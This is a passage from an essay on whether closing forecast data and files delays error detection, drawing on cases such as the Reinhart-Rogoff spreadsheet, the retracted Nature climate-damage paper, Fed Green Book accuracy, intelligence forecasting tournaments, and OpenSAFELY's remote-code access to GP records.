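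The weighting then magnified the effect of the missing years. Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country's high-debt years, then averaged the countries, so the UK's 19 years of high debt, with growth of 2.4%, counted the same as New Zealand's single year.

The seven remaining countries had average growth of 2.9% (Greece), 2.4% (Ireland), 2.4% (UK), 1.0% (Italy), 0.7% (Japan), −2.0% (United States) and −7.6% (New Zealand). These add up to −0.2, so their average rounds to 0.0%. New Zealand's figure was also miscopied as −7.9%, which lowers the average to the published −0.1%. Including all five of New Zealand's high-debt years would have raised its growth to 2.6% and the seven-country average to 1.4%.

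| Calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| As published | −0.1% |
| Only the formula corrected | 0.3% |
| Only the missing years restored | 1.4% |
| Only the weighting changed, so that every year counts equally | 1.7% |
| All of these | 2.2% |

(The middle rows also correct the copying mistake, which is worth 0.1 points.)

Correcting the famous spreadsheet error makes the least difference. The effects of the three problems also depend on each other. Introducing any one of them into the complete data, with every year weighted equally, lowers growth only from 2.2% to 1.9%. The collapse in growth appears when a single bad year represents a whole country and that country makes up a seventh of the sample. Outsiders could not have found this from the public data, which contained all the years.

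### What Reinhart and Rogoff answered

Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in *Responding to Our Critics*, say they acknowledged the formula error on the night they received the critique. They reject the charge that they picked their data selectively. They had left out Spain in the 1960s, when it had low debt and fast growth, and including it would have strengthened their result. Omitting Spain is good evidence against deliberate selection, but the excluded years matter no less to the answer.

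Reinhart and Rogoff called their weighting normal, and Rogoff explains that it stops the peculiarities of one country from dominating. Herndon and colleagues partly concede this. Successive years in one country resemble each other, so 19 British years may not deserve 19 times the weight of one New Zealand year. But the original paper gave no reason for weighting countries equally, and the choice affected the result.

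Reinhart and Rogoff also said that they had always relied on median growth, which was 1.6% for debt above 90% of GDP and about 3% for debt just below it. Three weeks after the critique, they recalculated everything in *Errata* (2013). The corrected post-war average for debt above 90% was 2.0% with one published history of New Zealand's GDP and 1.0% with another. The two histories differ on whether a boom and bust fell in 1950-51 or a year later, and official statistics begin only in 1955.

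The median also depends on which New Zealand series is used. Herndon and colleagues emphasise that, in Reinhart and Rogoff's own recalculation, the gap between the top two debt groups had shrunk to 0.4 points. With the other New Zealand series the gap is 1.0 point, which is the figure Reinhart and Rogoff had been giving all along. Nobody has the data that would settle the choice, so this was not a case of data being withheld.

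The critique overturned the claim that growth vanishes above 90%, but not the milder claim that growth tends to be somewhat lower when debt is high. Rogoff notes that his fuller 2012 paper had already put average growth above the 90% line at 2.3%. None of the recalculations shows whether debt slows growth or slow growth raises debt. The critics also made mistakes. Retraction Watch's *Influential Reinhart-Rogoff economics paper suffers spreadsheet error* (2013) quotes two corrections, one of them to a note that listed the countries the formula had left out but omitted Belgium.

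### Uzbekistan and the cost of climate change

On 17 April 2024, *Nature* published a paper by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. They estimated that climate change would cost the world $38 trillion a year by 2049 and cut average incomes by 19% within 26 years. Their data and code were public.

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, used the paper's damage function in the fifth version of its long-term climate scenarios. This formula converts changes in the climate into lost output. According to World Commerce Review's *Understanding the economic losses from climate change*, it produced much higher losses than the network's previous formula. The NGFS (2025) says that its scenarios are not forecasts, but the damage function in them estimates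 how the economy responds to the weather, and that estimate can be wrong whatever emissions path a scenario assumes.

Solomon Hsiang, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan of Stanford University tested the paper by removing one country at a time and recalculating. The results barely changed until they removed Uzbekistan, according to the Daily Herald. Without it, the projected loss by 2050 fell from 19% to 6%, and the loss by 2100 from 62% to 23%, according to The Daily Climate's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast*.

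The Uzbek figures showed the economy shrinking by nearly 90% in 2000 and some regions growing by over 90% in 2010. World Bank data, quoted in Fergana's *Errors in Data on Uzbekistan Skewed Global Climate Damage Forecasts*, put the country's growth over 40 years between −0.2% and 7.7%. The Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the 2000 collapse to a currency conversion. The figures for 1995-99 were converted at market exchange rates instead of rates adjusted for price differences, while the figures from 2000 came from the national statistics agency. The institute's explanation does not cover the 2010 jumps.

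One small country could have this effect because regression usually picks the line that minimises the sum of the squared errors. A growth figure 90 points from normal therefore adds 324 times (18 × 18) as much to that sum as one 5 points from normal. The line shifts towards the extreme figure, and the regression attributes part of it to Uzbekistan's weather that year.

Hsiang's team found the mistake by re-fitting the model, though plotting each country's growth would probably have revealed it too. Wenz and Kotz missed it even though they had helped build the regional dataset they used.

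### Regions that move together

Christof Schötz, of the Technical University of Munich and the Potsdam Institute, found a different fault in the same files. Earlier studies had mostly used data for whole countries. Kotz and his colleagues divided each country into about 20 regions, which gave them many more observations, but they calculated their uncertainty as if the regions were independent.

Schötz (2025), in *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, checked this by examining the model's residuals, the part of growth it did not explain. Residuals for two regions of the same country had an average correlation of 0.65, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they move in step. For a simple average, 20 regions with that correlation contain about as much information as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.65), or 1.5, independent regions.

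He repeated the original calculation, allowing for these links. The damage under high and low emissions became distinguishable in 2049 in the *Nature* paper, but not until after 2100 in his version. He also found that annual average temperature, the most important variable in the paper, had no statistically significant effect once he corrected the uncertainty. His results show that this dataset cannot measure the economic harm from climate change as precisely as the paper reported, not that the harm is small.

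Kotz and his colleagues broadly accepted both critiques and posted a revised analysis on 6 August 2025, the day the journal published the first critique. They corrected the Uzbek data, dropped growth figures that spanned two data sources, added a term for long-run trends and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. The estimated loss by mid-century fell only from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11-29% to 6-31%.

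The Potsdam Institute says the result is now less sensitive to Uzbekistan, because the estimate without that country falls inside the main uncertainty range. This is limited reassurance, because the range now starts at 6%, the figure Hsiang's team got when it left Uzbekistan out of the original model.

Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision had not resolved his objection. He said regions are linked because they belong to the same economy, not because they are close. The authors answered that the correlations fade with distance. These claims can both be true. In Schötz's analysis of the original model, regions over 1,000 kilometres apart had a correlation of 0.66 if they were in the same country and about zero if they were not. Most distant pairs are in different countries, so the average correlation over all pairs will fade with distance even if correlations within Russia or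 China do not. The revised model may behave differently, but anyone can test that because the authors posted its data and code too.

*Nature* retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. The authors agreed that the changes were "too substantial for a correction" and planned to submit the new version for peer review. The NGFS, the central banks' network, responded more slowly than the critics. In August it had told users, in a notice on its NGFS (2024) scenarios page, that the authors' revision had "limited impacts on results". On the day *Nature* retracted the paper, the NGFS told users to take the retraction into account when using the scenarios and promised a new method for the next version, due at the end of 2026. The NGFS's list of reports from April to late October 2026 includes no new long-term scenarios.

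Because the data were open, critics could check the analysis without asking permission, and they found the exact cell that was wrong. But the referees had not caught the error before publication, and the central banks adopted the damage function anyway.

### The West Coast rail franchise

The British government used to let private companies bid to run trains on a route for a fixed number of years. Ticket sales depend on the economy, so an optimistic bidder might promise the government large payments and then fail in a recession. In the competition for the InterCity West Coast route, the Department for Transport therefore required the winner's parent company to provide a subordinated loan facility, which was risk capital that the operator would lose if it walked away from the contract. The department used a forecasting tool, the GDP Resilience Model, to work out how much each bidder should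 provide.

In August 2012 the Department for Transport chose FirstGroup over Virgin, which was already running the route. Virgin went to court, and officials preparing the department's defence found serious flaws in the process. On 3 October the Transport Secretary cancelled the competition. The Laidlaw Inquiry (2012), led by Sam Laidlaw, a non-executive member of the department's board, reported its first findings that month and its final ones on 6 December.

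The central flaw was in how the department calculated the loans. According to Rail UK, Laidlaw found that the department had used a flawed and inconsistent method to guide bidders on the amount. One input was the elasticity of revenue to GDP, the percentage by which ticket revenue changes when GDP changes by 1%. The inquiry's appendices show an elasticity of 1.8 in the guidance on adjusting bids for risk, 1.4 in the GDP Resilience Model, and 1.25 in the franchise agreement, which corresponded to the model's 1.4.

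If GDP turns out 5% lower than expected, a franchise with £1 billion a year in revenue loses £90 million at an elasticity of 1.8 and £70 million at 1.4. A department can have good reasons for using different values at different stages, but a bidder that does not know which value applies at which stage cannot work out how much capital its bid will require.

Local Government Lawyer's *DfT was aware of risk of legal challenge over West Coast franchise* reports Laidlaw's finding that the department knew about the lack of transparency before anybody sued and decided to accept the risk of a challenge. Some insiders could not check the figures either. *DfT's reputation damaged by a calamitous West Coast story* (Forster, 2012) reports that Theresa Villiers, the rail minister who approved the award, had not been told how the loans were calculated, and that some officials had hidden their concerns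 from senior managers and ministers.

Legal action exposed the faults within seven weeks of the award, but it did not make the model public. The department removed commercially sensitive passages before publishing Laidlaw's first report. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), which drew on the same evidence, says that quality assurance was inadequate but does not comment on how large the loan should have been. The public therefore learned that the calculation was wrong but not what the correct figure was.

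The department did not contest the findings. It gave Virgin a two-year extension. According to the UK government, the department also began putting one director general in charge of rail policy and franchising, and improving its mix of professional skills.

Only someone with a legal grievance and the money to pursue it can use this route. Virgin stood to lose a large business. An economist who suspected that the elasticities were inconsistent would have had no contract at stake and probably no legal case.

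### Surgisphere

In May 2020, two leading medical journals published studies based on patient records that Surgisphere, a small company near Chicago, said it had gathered from hospitals around the world. The *New England Journal of Medicine* paper, published on 1 May, looked at heart disease and Covid-19. The *Lancet* paper, published three weeks later, found no benefit from the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in Covid-19 patients and suggested they could cause harm. The World Health Organization then suspended the hydroxychloroquine part of its Solidarity trial, according to Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Authors retract Lancet study indicating hydroxychloroquine was linked with higher death rates*.

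Outsiders had only the papers, but those were enough to raise suspicion. ContagionLive's *Surgisphere's Hydroxychloroquine Data Under Intense Scrutiny* reports that clinicians and researchers doubted whether anyone could have assembled so much data so quickly. Both journals published warnings in early June, and the WHO restarted its trial.

Surgisphere's founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the *Lancet* paper's four authors. The other three, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, commissioned an independent review with his consent. According to their retraction, Surgisphere refused to give the reviewers the full dataset, its client contracts or the full report of an audit, saying that this would breach client agreements and confidentiality. The reviewers withdrew, and the three authors said they could no longer vouch for the data. Both papers were retracted within two days of the journals' warnings, according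 to TCTMD's *COVID-19 Upset*. Desai declined to comment on the *Lancet* retraction.

The retraction does not establish whether the records were invented, badly compiled or genuine. An honest company with real hospital records might also have refused to hand them over, so the refusal alone proves little. The papers were retracted on the principle that an analysis nobody can verify should not stand. Government forecasts, by contrast, usually remain in use until somebody shows that they are wrong, which is much harder to do without the data.

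### How long the errors lasted

One measure of the harm done by restricting data is how long errors go unexposed. This measure gives an odd result for these analyses.

| Analysis | What outsiders had at first | Time from release to exposure | What the checkers could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinhart and Rogoff | Country data, but not the working spreadsheet | 3 years and 3 months | The exact causes and a corrected figure |
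| Kotz, Levermann and Wenz | All the data and code | About 16 months | The exact causes, with the corrected figure still in dispute |
| West Coast franchise | Guidance for bidders | 7 weeks | The causes, but no public corrected figure |
| Surgisphere (*Lancet*) | The paper only | About 2 weeks | That nobody could verify the data |

The fully open analysis stood for over a year, while the one whose data nobody ever saw lasted a fortnight. The times in the table mostly reflect how many people wanted to check and how implausible the result looked from outside, so they don't show that secrecy helps critics. Doctors all over the world were arguing about hydroxychloroquine in May 2020, and Virgin had a franchise at stake, but few people had as strong a reason to look through regional GDP figures for Central Asia.

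A fairer measure of the delay runs from when somebody first tries to check a result to when somebody succeeds. Herndon and his colleagues needed 11 days with the spreadsheet. If Baker had received the same file in 2010 and been as thorough, the errors could have come out more than two years earlier, before Ryan's 2013 budget. This is the best estimate these cases offer of the delay caused by a restriction, but it is a high one, because Baker might have missed the errors. An earlier correction also might not have changed policy, since politicians who wanted to cut spending had other arguments.

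Nobody had to wait for the climate paper's data, so the delay has other causes. Open data can help people find an error sooner without making the error public sooner. Pielke, a longstanding critic of this kind of research, says in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* that *Nature* took more than 18 months to retract the paper after first learning of its flaws. If he is right, somebody told the journal within about seven weeks of publication, and most of the 16 months were spent reviewing the critiques. The central banks would then probably have adopted the damage function when the journal already had reason to doubt it.

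The last column of the table is more closely related to access than to the dates. Critics with the working files could say which cells were wrong and by how much, while those with a partial view could say only that something was wrong. A decision-maker who hears only that must either ignore the warning or discard the whole analysis.

### Errors that leave no case

Somebody found a fault in each of these analyses. An influential forecast with a serious but unnoticed error looks like a good one, so it appears in no case history. Restricted data make such errors more likely to stay hidden, and case histories will therefore tend to understate the harm done by restricting data.

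Comparing only the errors that have been found can make closed analyses look more reliable than they are. Suppose there are 100 open analyses and 100 closed ones, with 20 serious errors in each group. Outsiders find 10 of the errors in the open group, after a year on average. They find only two in the closed group, both within a month, because the results were obviously absurd. A historian who collects the known failures could conclude that closed analyses are more reliable and are corrected sooner, even though both groups had the same number of errors and 18 of the flawed closed analyses are still in use. The average time to detection leaves out those 18, which do the most harm.

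Selection can also have the opposite effect, because journalists like stories about hidden data and have little reason to cover a closed forecast that turns out to be sound.

Still, a single case can disprove a sweeping claim. The climate paper disproves the idea that open data and code will expose an error before anyone relies on it. Reinhart and Rogoff's paper shows that posting the underlying data may not let anyone check a result if the working file stays private. The Surgisphere papers show that outsiders can sometimes discredit an analysis without any data.

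A collection of scandals can't show how often any of this happens. Finding out requires checking analyses that nobody suspects. The Institute for Replication's volunteers came close to doing this, but nearly all of the papers they checked came with their files. Doing the same for closed forecasts would first require persuading someone to release the files.

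## Whether forecasters with private data are more accurate

An institution may take years to agree to release the files behind a forecast, or may never agree. Outsiders can still test the forecast by making their own from public data and comparing the two. What a disagreement means depends on how accurate each side usually is. If insiders are usually much more accurate, a disagreement mostly shows that the outsiders are missing something. If the two are about equally accurate, it is a good reason to question the official forecast, even while its inputs remain private.

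Forecasters with private data might be more accurate because they have better data, a better method or more staff. Access to the data is essential for outsiders only if the data explains the advantage, since they can copy a published method and hire more staff if they have the money. Few comparisons separate these explanations, because groups with private data usually also have their own methods and more staff.

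### The Federal Reserve's staff forecasts

Before each meeting of the committee that sets American interest rates, Federal Reserve staff forecast inflation and output in a document long known as the Green Book, which the Fed publishes about five years later. These forecasts predict figures that the government publishes, whereas the Fed's stress tests of banks use the banks' confidential records.

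*Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 1996) compared Green Book forecasts up to 1991 with three commercial sources: the forecasts of the firm Data Resources, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and a survey of about 50 banks, companies and consultancies. The *American Economic Review* published the final version as *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 2000).

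They asked whether a commercial forecaster would have gained by seeing the Fed's forecast. With A for actual inflation, P for the private forecast and F for the Fed's, they estimated:

A − P = a + b(F − P)

Suppose a is zero, private forecasters expect inflation of 4%, and the Fed expects 5%. If b is 0, inflation averages 4%, and the Fed's forecast adds nothing. If b is 1, inflation averages 5%, and the private forecasters should discard their own forecast and use the Fed's. For forecasts beyond the current quarter, b was typically between 1 and 1.5.

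The Fed foresaw the sharp fall in inflation in the early 1980s and the commercial forecasters did not, but b stayed at around 1 when Romer and Romer left out 1979-84. b also changed little when they used the Fed's forecast from the month before the private one. The Fed had an advantage on output as well, though b varied more.

Early access to data probably does not explain the Fed's forecasting advantage. According to Romer and Romer, the Fed received figures such as unemployment at most a few days before the public. Such a short lead should help most with forecasts of the current quarter, but the Fed's advantage on inflation was smallest for that quarter and extended to forecasts many quarters ahead. Output is a partial exception, because the Fed compiles the index of industrial production and may have known more about the current quarter.

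The Fed also knows more than anyone about its own plans, but that probably doesn't explain why its inflation forecasts were more accurate. Interest rates take at least three or four quarters to affect inflation much, and the Fed's forecasts were already more accurate one or two quarters ahead. If the Fed had forecast high inflation because it secretly planned to loosen policy, rate cuts should have followed. Rates tended to rise instead, although this evidence was weaker. Romer and Romer concluded that the staff were better at interpreting information, and noted that the Fed spent far more on forecasting than the largest commercial firms. These findings don't separate the effect of better methods from that of more staff, but they are evidence against secret data as the explanation.

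### How the advantage changed after 1991

D'Agostino and Whelan (2007), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, repeated the comparison with forecasts up to 2001. They used the Survey of Professional Forecasters and two naive rules that anyone could apply. One rule predicts that inflation will equal its average over the past four quarters, and the other predicts that output will grow at its average rate so far.

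The table shows the typical error of each, which is the square root of the reported mean squared error. All figures are in percentage points of annual growth in prices or output.

| Forecast | Period | Fed staff | Private forecasters | Naive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current quarter | 1974-91 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.79 |
| Inflation, current quarter | 1992-2001 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Inflation, four quarters ahead | 1974-91 | 1.57 | 2.01 | 2.55 |
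| Inflation, four quarters ahead | 1992-2001 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Output, current quarter | 1974-91 | 2.68 | 2.78 | 4.34 |
| Output, current quarter | 1992-2001 | 1.93 | 1.91 | 2.07 |
| Output, four quarters ahead | 1974-91 | 3.12 | 3.29 | 3.48 |
| Output, four quarters ahead | 1992-2001 | 2.40 | 2.18 | 2.12 |

The Fed's advantage in forecasting output disappeared. In the later period, its staff's year-ahead forecasts were less accurate than those of private forecasters, and significantly less accurate than always predicting average growth.

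The change is harder to judge for inflation. D'Agostino and Whelan found that the Fed's forecast still added information to the private one for the current quarter, but no longer added a statistically significant amount three and four quarters ahead. They conclude that the Fed had lost its advantage at the horizon that matters most for setting interest rates. But the Fed's typical error a year ahead was 22% smaller than the private forecasters' in the earlier period and still 20% smaller in the later one. The gap halved in percentage points because both sets of errors halved. Forty quarters of calm inflation may be too few to show whether the advantage had disappeared or had become hard to measure.

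Inflation also became close to random in the later period, so extra staff or data were of little use in forecasting it. In D'Agostino and Whelan's simplest model, 84% of an unexpected rise in inflation carried over to the next quarter in the earlier period, but only 32% did in the later one. After four quarters, half of the rise would have remained in the earlier period (0.84⁴) but only 1% in the later one (0.32⁴).

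D'Agostino and Whelan doubt that the Fed's large staff fully explains its original advantage, since a large staff should have helped after 1991 too. They suggest that the staff used to know better than outsiders how much inflation the committee would tolerate. In February 1994 the Fed began announcing its interest rate decisions, and it later added statements about the economy. If these announcements closed the gap, they did so by revealing the Fed's intentions rather than its data. The staff's remaining advantage on current inflation probably came from following prices in great detail, including one-off events such as changes in state sales taxes. Whelan once worked on that team, as disclosed in the paper.

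### What a five-year delay does to checking

The five-year rule lets outsiders check the Fed's forecasts thoroughly against outcomes, but only after a long delay. Because the Fed releases the whole series, outsiders can score every forecast, including the bad ones. The delay also makes the comparison with private forecasters cleaner, since they could not have copied the Green Book.

But these scores measure how accurate the staff were years ago. When Romer and Romer's final paper came out in 2000, the Fed's advantage on output had already been fading for years. More than half of the forecasts that D'Agostino and Whelan later used to show this had not been released or did not yet exist. Their comparison stops in 2001, so it doesn't cover the staff's forecasts of the inflation of 2021 and 2022. Under a five-year rule, outsiders could not see any staff forecast from 2021 before 2026, long after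 the committee had made the decisions that relied on it.

In the meantime, outsiders can make a rough guess at the closed forecast from the Fed's actions. Romer and Romer estimated that when the Fed raised its interest rate target by one percentage point, its inflation forecast for the coming year was about a quarter of a point above the commercial ones. Commercial forecasters responded by raising theirs by a tenth to a fifth of a point. Outsiders can infer from a rate change whether the Fed's forecast is higher or lower than the commercial ones, but not why.

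### Where the 30% claim comes from

Intelligence agencies have secrets of a kind that the Fed's staff mostly lacked, so they offer a more direct test of whether private data makes forecasts more accurate. In the best-known result, amateurs without access to secrets beat professional analysts by about 30%.

Evidence on this question comes from two projects that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, supported from 2010. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes both. One was a prediction market on the intelligence agencies' classified network, where 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts. They used points to trade shares in events, such as North Korea testing a nuclear weapon by a certain date. A share paid one point if the event happened, so a price of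 0.6 points implied a 60% chance.

The other was a tournament between research teams, which the Good Judgment Project won. Its leaders, the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, recruited people from outside the agencies, trained them and asked them directly for probabilities. They called the top 2% superforecasters. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the project's best methods of combining forecasts favoured the correct outcome 86.2% of the time.

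The tournament used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, so a claim that one group is 30% more accurate means that its score is 30% lower. A small difference between forecasts can produce a gap that large. For an event that happens, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 and one of 76% scores 0.058, about 36% lower.

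Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, trace the claim to David Ignatius's *Washington Post* column of 1 November 2013. Citing a participant, Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. By April 2014, The Washington Times (2014) had repeated a similar figure from NPR for the best 1% of forecasters.

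The study people usually cite for the figure came later. Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues compared the project with the classified market on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, and found that the project's best method scored 34.7% better. But fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius wrote his column, so he must have relied mostly on something else, perhaps the previous year's results. Nobody has published the comparison he described.

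### What the comparison measured

Goldstein's 34.7% came from a formula called All Surveys Logit, which combined the forecasts of thousands of ordinary participants and a few dozen superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler concede that it was not a score for superforecasters alone, although their company would benefit if it were.

The most detailed objections are in a review for the consultancy Arb, which its researchers posted under their forum names (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*). The All Surveys Logit method gave more weight to people with a good record or relevant expertise, then pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%. The push makes sense because the combined forecast of people with different evidence tends to be too cautious. If ten people each say 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence justifies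 more than 70%.

The classified market had no such formula. The Good Judgment Project's ordinary prediction market did about as well as the classified one, and a plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than either. The review therefore attributes at least part of the 34.7% to the formula. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* supports this by quoting Tetlock, who put the lead over the classified market at 25 or 30%, about the same as the superforecasters' lead over the project's own market.

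Goldstein and his colleagues also chose All Surveys Logit after comparing many methods on the same questions, which tends to make the winner look more accurate than it is. They respond that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it, so the choice probably added little to its apparent accuracy.

The comparison between the two markets is the fairest test of classified access, and it suggests that access added almost nothing to accuracy. But the secrets could have helped while something else about the classified market hurt. Its participants were volunteers with other jobs, and a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble, while Good Judgment's forecasters received gift cards for taking part. Access could also do some harm as well as good, because people tend to give secret information too much weight, according to research cited by a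 commenter on the Arb review. The choice of questions may have mattered too, since questions put to both groups had to be about events that outsiders could understand and eventually verify. Secrets probably help more with questions that outsiders are not allowed to ask.

Outsiders cannot settle whether forecasters with private data are more accurate by reanalysing the data. The Good Judgment Project's forecasts are public, but much of the information about the classified market is secret. Of the project's 161 questions that year, 139 also appeared on the classified market, and even Good Judgment does not know which ones.

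### Analysts with the same clearance

Comparing forecasters who all have classified access better isolates the effect of method. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the classified market with 41 of the agencies' own reports, each the consensus of leading analysts from several agencies.

Stastny and Lehner turned statements in the reports into 99 questions. Because the reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence" instead of numbers, five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability the reports implied for each question. The market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the outcome than the analysts' estimates. If a report implied a 60% chance of something that then happened, the market would typically have been at about 71%.

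Both sides had classified access, so it cannot explain this gap. Pooling many people's judgements and updating them daily seems to have helped. The readers also gave their own probabilities before and after reading each report, and on average the reports did not make their forecasts more accurate.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, objects that the market's participants chose to take part and may have been unusually good at forecasting. Analysts who write reports also face much more pressure to account for what they say. Mandel's most damaging point is that, among the five readers, those whose own forecasts were poor also found poor forecasts in the reports. The correlation between the two scores was 0.98, so the study may have measured the readers as much as the reports. Timing is also a problem,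 because readers sometimes saw a report months after its publication, while the market price reflected that day's news. Stastny and Lehner collected a second set of estimates that allowed for later events, but those relied even more on the readers.

The 0.114 figure is therefore uncertain, but US intelligence agencies have no better one. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the agencies do not systematically score their own estimates.

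### Richer data in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub seems ideal for measuring the value of private data, because its teams were free to use any private data and all forecast the same public counts. Cramer and colleagues report that in a typical week, 37 models forecast deaths, 30 forecast cases and 11 forecast hospital admissions.

Comparing the teams does not cleanly test whether private data improves accuracy, because the teams differed in other ways. A group with access to hospital records might also have had more modellers or a better program. The teams' descriptions of their methods are too brief to sort the models by the data their makers had. The organisers could have isolated the effect of private data by asking each team that had it for two forecasts, one with the data and one without.

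The hub's baseline sets a limit on how much extra data could have helped. Three-quarters of models failed to beat it on cases in September 2021, so even if their data were excellent, they would have done at least as well by repeating last week's number. Most models did beat the baseline on deaths, probably because people die weeks after they test positive, so a rise in cases gives warning of a rise in deaths. That warning was available to everybody, because case counts were public.

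Private data can also make a forecast worse. In March 2020, British modellers received a confidential, detailed line list that left them about two weeks behind the epidemic.

Comparing a well-informed team with the hub's combined forecast is also difficult because the combination may leave out what that team knows. For cases and hospital admissions, the hub and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the equally weighted median of all the models. Suppose that five teams forecast 800, 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 4,000 deaths. The median is 1,000, while the average is 1,560. The median limits the damage if the fifth team has made a mistake, but it also ignores useful information if that team has seen hospital records that the other four have not.

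For deaths, the two organisations combined the models differently, giving weight only to the ten with the best interval scores over the previous 12 weeks. A team with better data can gain influence that way, but only after weeks of good forecasts, and by then the wave its data revealed may have passed. An expert who wants to use private data in an emergency would have to persuade people of its value before the resulting forecasts have been scored.

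### How much weight an outside forecast deserves

D'Agostino and Whelan calculated the combination of the Fed's forecast and the private one that best matched actual inflation, which gives a rough estimate of how useful an outside forecast is as a check. For inflation four quarters ahead in 1974-91, the Fed's forecast got a weight of 1.57 and the private one a weight of −0.53. When private forecasters predicted higher inflation than the Fed, that was therefore, if anything, a reason to expect lower inflation. In 1992-2001 the weights were 0.28 for the Fed and 0.34 for the private forecasters. Both are imprecise, but they suggest that a disagreement in that period was worth taking seriously, whether the private forecast was higher or lower than the Fed's.

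For inflation in the current quarter, the Fed's weight in the later period was 0.71 and the private forecasters' was 0.20. Private forecasters were a weak check on the Fed's estimates of current inflation, which its staff tracked closely, but a better check on its forecasts for a year ahead. The year-ahead forecasts matter more for setting interest rates, which cannot affect inflation in the current quarter.

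The same calculation is impossible for most forecasts that governments keep closed, because it requires a long series of official forecasts, public forecasts of the same quantity, and outcomes to compare them with. Long-range scenarios have no such record, so nobody can say whether insiders make better ones.

A check also has to reach decision-makers. The classified prediction market seems to have been more accurate than the agencies' own reports, and its users were cleared to read everything those reports were based on. But one official interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence assessments cited the market in its lifetime. Of the 25 interviewees, 60% blamed bureaucratic politics for this, and 56% said that analysts and decision-makers had little interest in numerical probabilities. Only 8% blamed the difficulty of seeing how the forecasters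 had reached their numbers. The market's funding ended in 2020.

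## Ways to give outsiders access without full publication

Institutions can usually give a reason for keeping a forecast's files closed, and several of these reasons are good. The strongest is privacy, because health records can identify people even after names are removed. According to OpenSAFELY, a system for analysing English medical records, someone misusing such records could find a celebrity's entire record by searching for public facts. Commercial rights can also prevent publication. Imperial could not publish the LandScan population data used in Report 9, and some companies sell the model itself. Regulators also worry about gaming, in which a firm learns the formula that will be used to judge it and changes its business to suit the formula without becoming any safer.

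Other institutions fear misuse. In its 2026 reply to the Covid Inquiry, the UK government gave "unintended or harmful outcomes" as a reason to hold back advice. Critics can also pick whichever analysis of open data suits them. The last reason is a lack of staff time. Imperial's modellers told CovidSim users that they were too busy to help.

Each scheme below deals with one or two of these reasons, but usually lets outsiders check less than they could with the complete files.

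### Running an outsider's code on confidential records

English GP records cover almost the whole population in great detail. Earlier plans to copy them into a central database and distribute them caused so much alarm that 3 million people opted out of research, according to the Bennett Institute (2025) at the University of Oxford, which built OpenSAFELY. Its system leaves the records in the data centres of the companies that already store them, and moves the researcher's code instead:

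1. The researcher applies to NHS England, which approves projects. The proposal has to show a likely public benefit and have ethical approval.
2. The researcher writes the analysis on their own computer, using dummy data. These are randomly generated records with the same structure as the real ones.
3. The researcher submits the finished code, and the software runs it on the real records. A public log shows who requested the run, what it did and when.
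4. The researcher sees tables and graphs inside a secure system, and asks permission to take some of them out. At least two trained people check each file for anything that could identify a patient. Most requests take them less than seven days.
5. The code becomes public when the researcher shares the results, or at most 12 months after it first ran on real records.

During the pandemic, researchers used the system to analyse 17 million records, and their work shaped national policy on shielding vulnerable people, according to the University of Oxford. By spring 2026, analysts at 30 organisations had used it for over 200 projects, and OpenSAFELY (2026) reports more than 100 published outputs. The doctors' union, the Royal College of GPs and the privacy campaigners medConfidential had objected to earlier national schemes, but all three wrote to the government in support of this one.

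Because the code is public, an approved outsider can use the system to rerun another team's analysis or re-fit it with different assumptions. The numbers may not match exactly, since the GP records keep changing. The public log also helps people detect misuse. If a critic tries forty versions of an analysis and reports one, the other thirty-nine are still on record, whereas an analyst working on open data at home leaves no such record.

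Inspecting the input data is harder because outsiders never see individual records, so they can find only the errors they think of looking for. Dummy data discourage people from adjusting an analysis as they go, which the Bennett Institute considers an advantage. This helps when testing a hypothesis, but it makes unknown mistakes harder to find, because random records will not contain the oddities of the real ones. Removing one country at a time, the test that exposed the Uzbek figures in the *Nature* climate paper, would work well by remote code, but removing one patient at a time probably would not get past the checkers.

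The system also depends on other people's permission. Until 2025, the government's legal directions limited it to Covid-related research, and it first invited applications on other health topics in 2026. In January 2026, research access to the records held by Optum, one of the two main suppliers, was closed while the company and NHS England settled the funding. The scheme does not save staff time either, because it needs trained checkers, a team to handle the legal paperwork, and experienced users to guide new ones through their first project.

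### Giving the files to a second team

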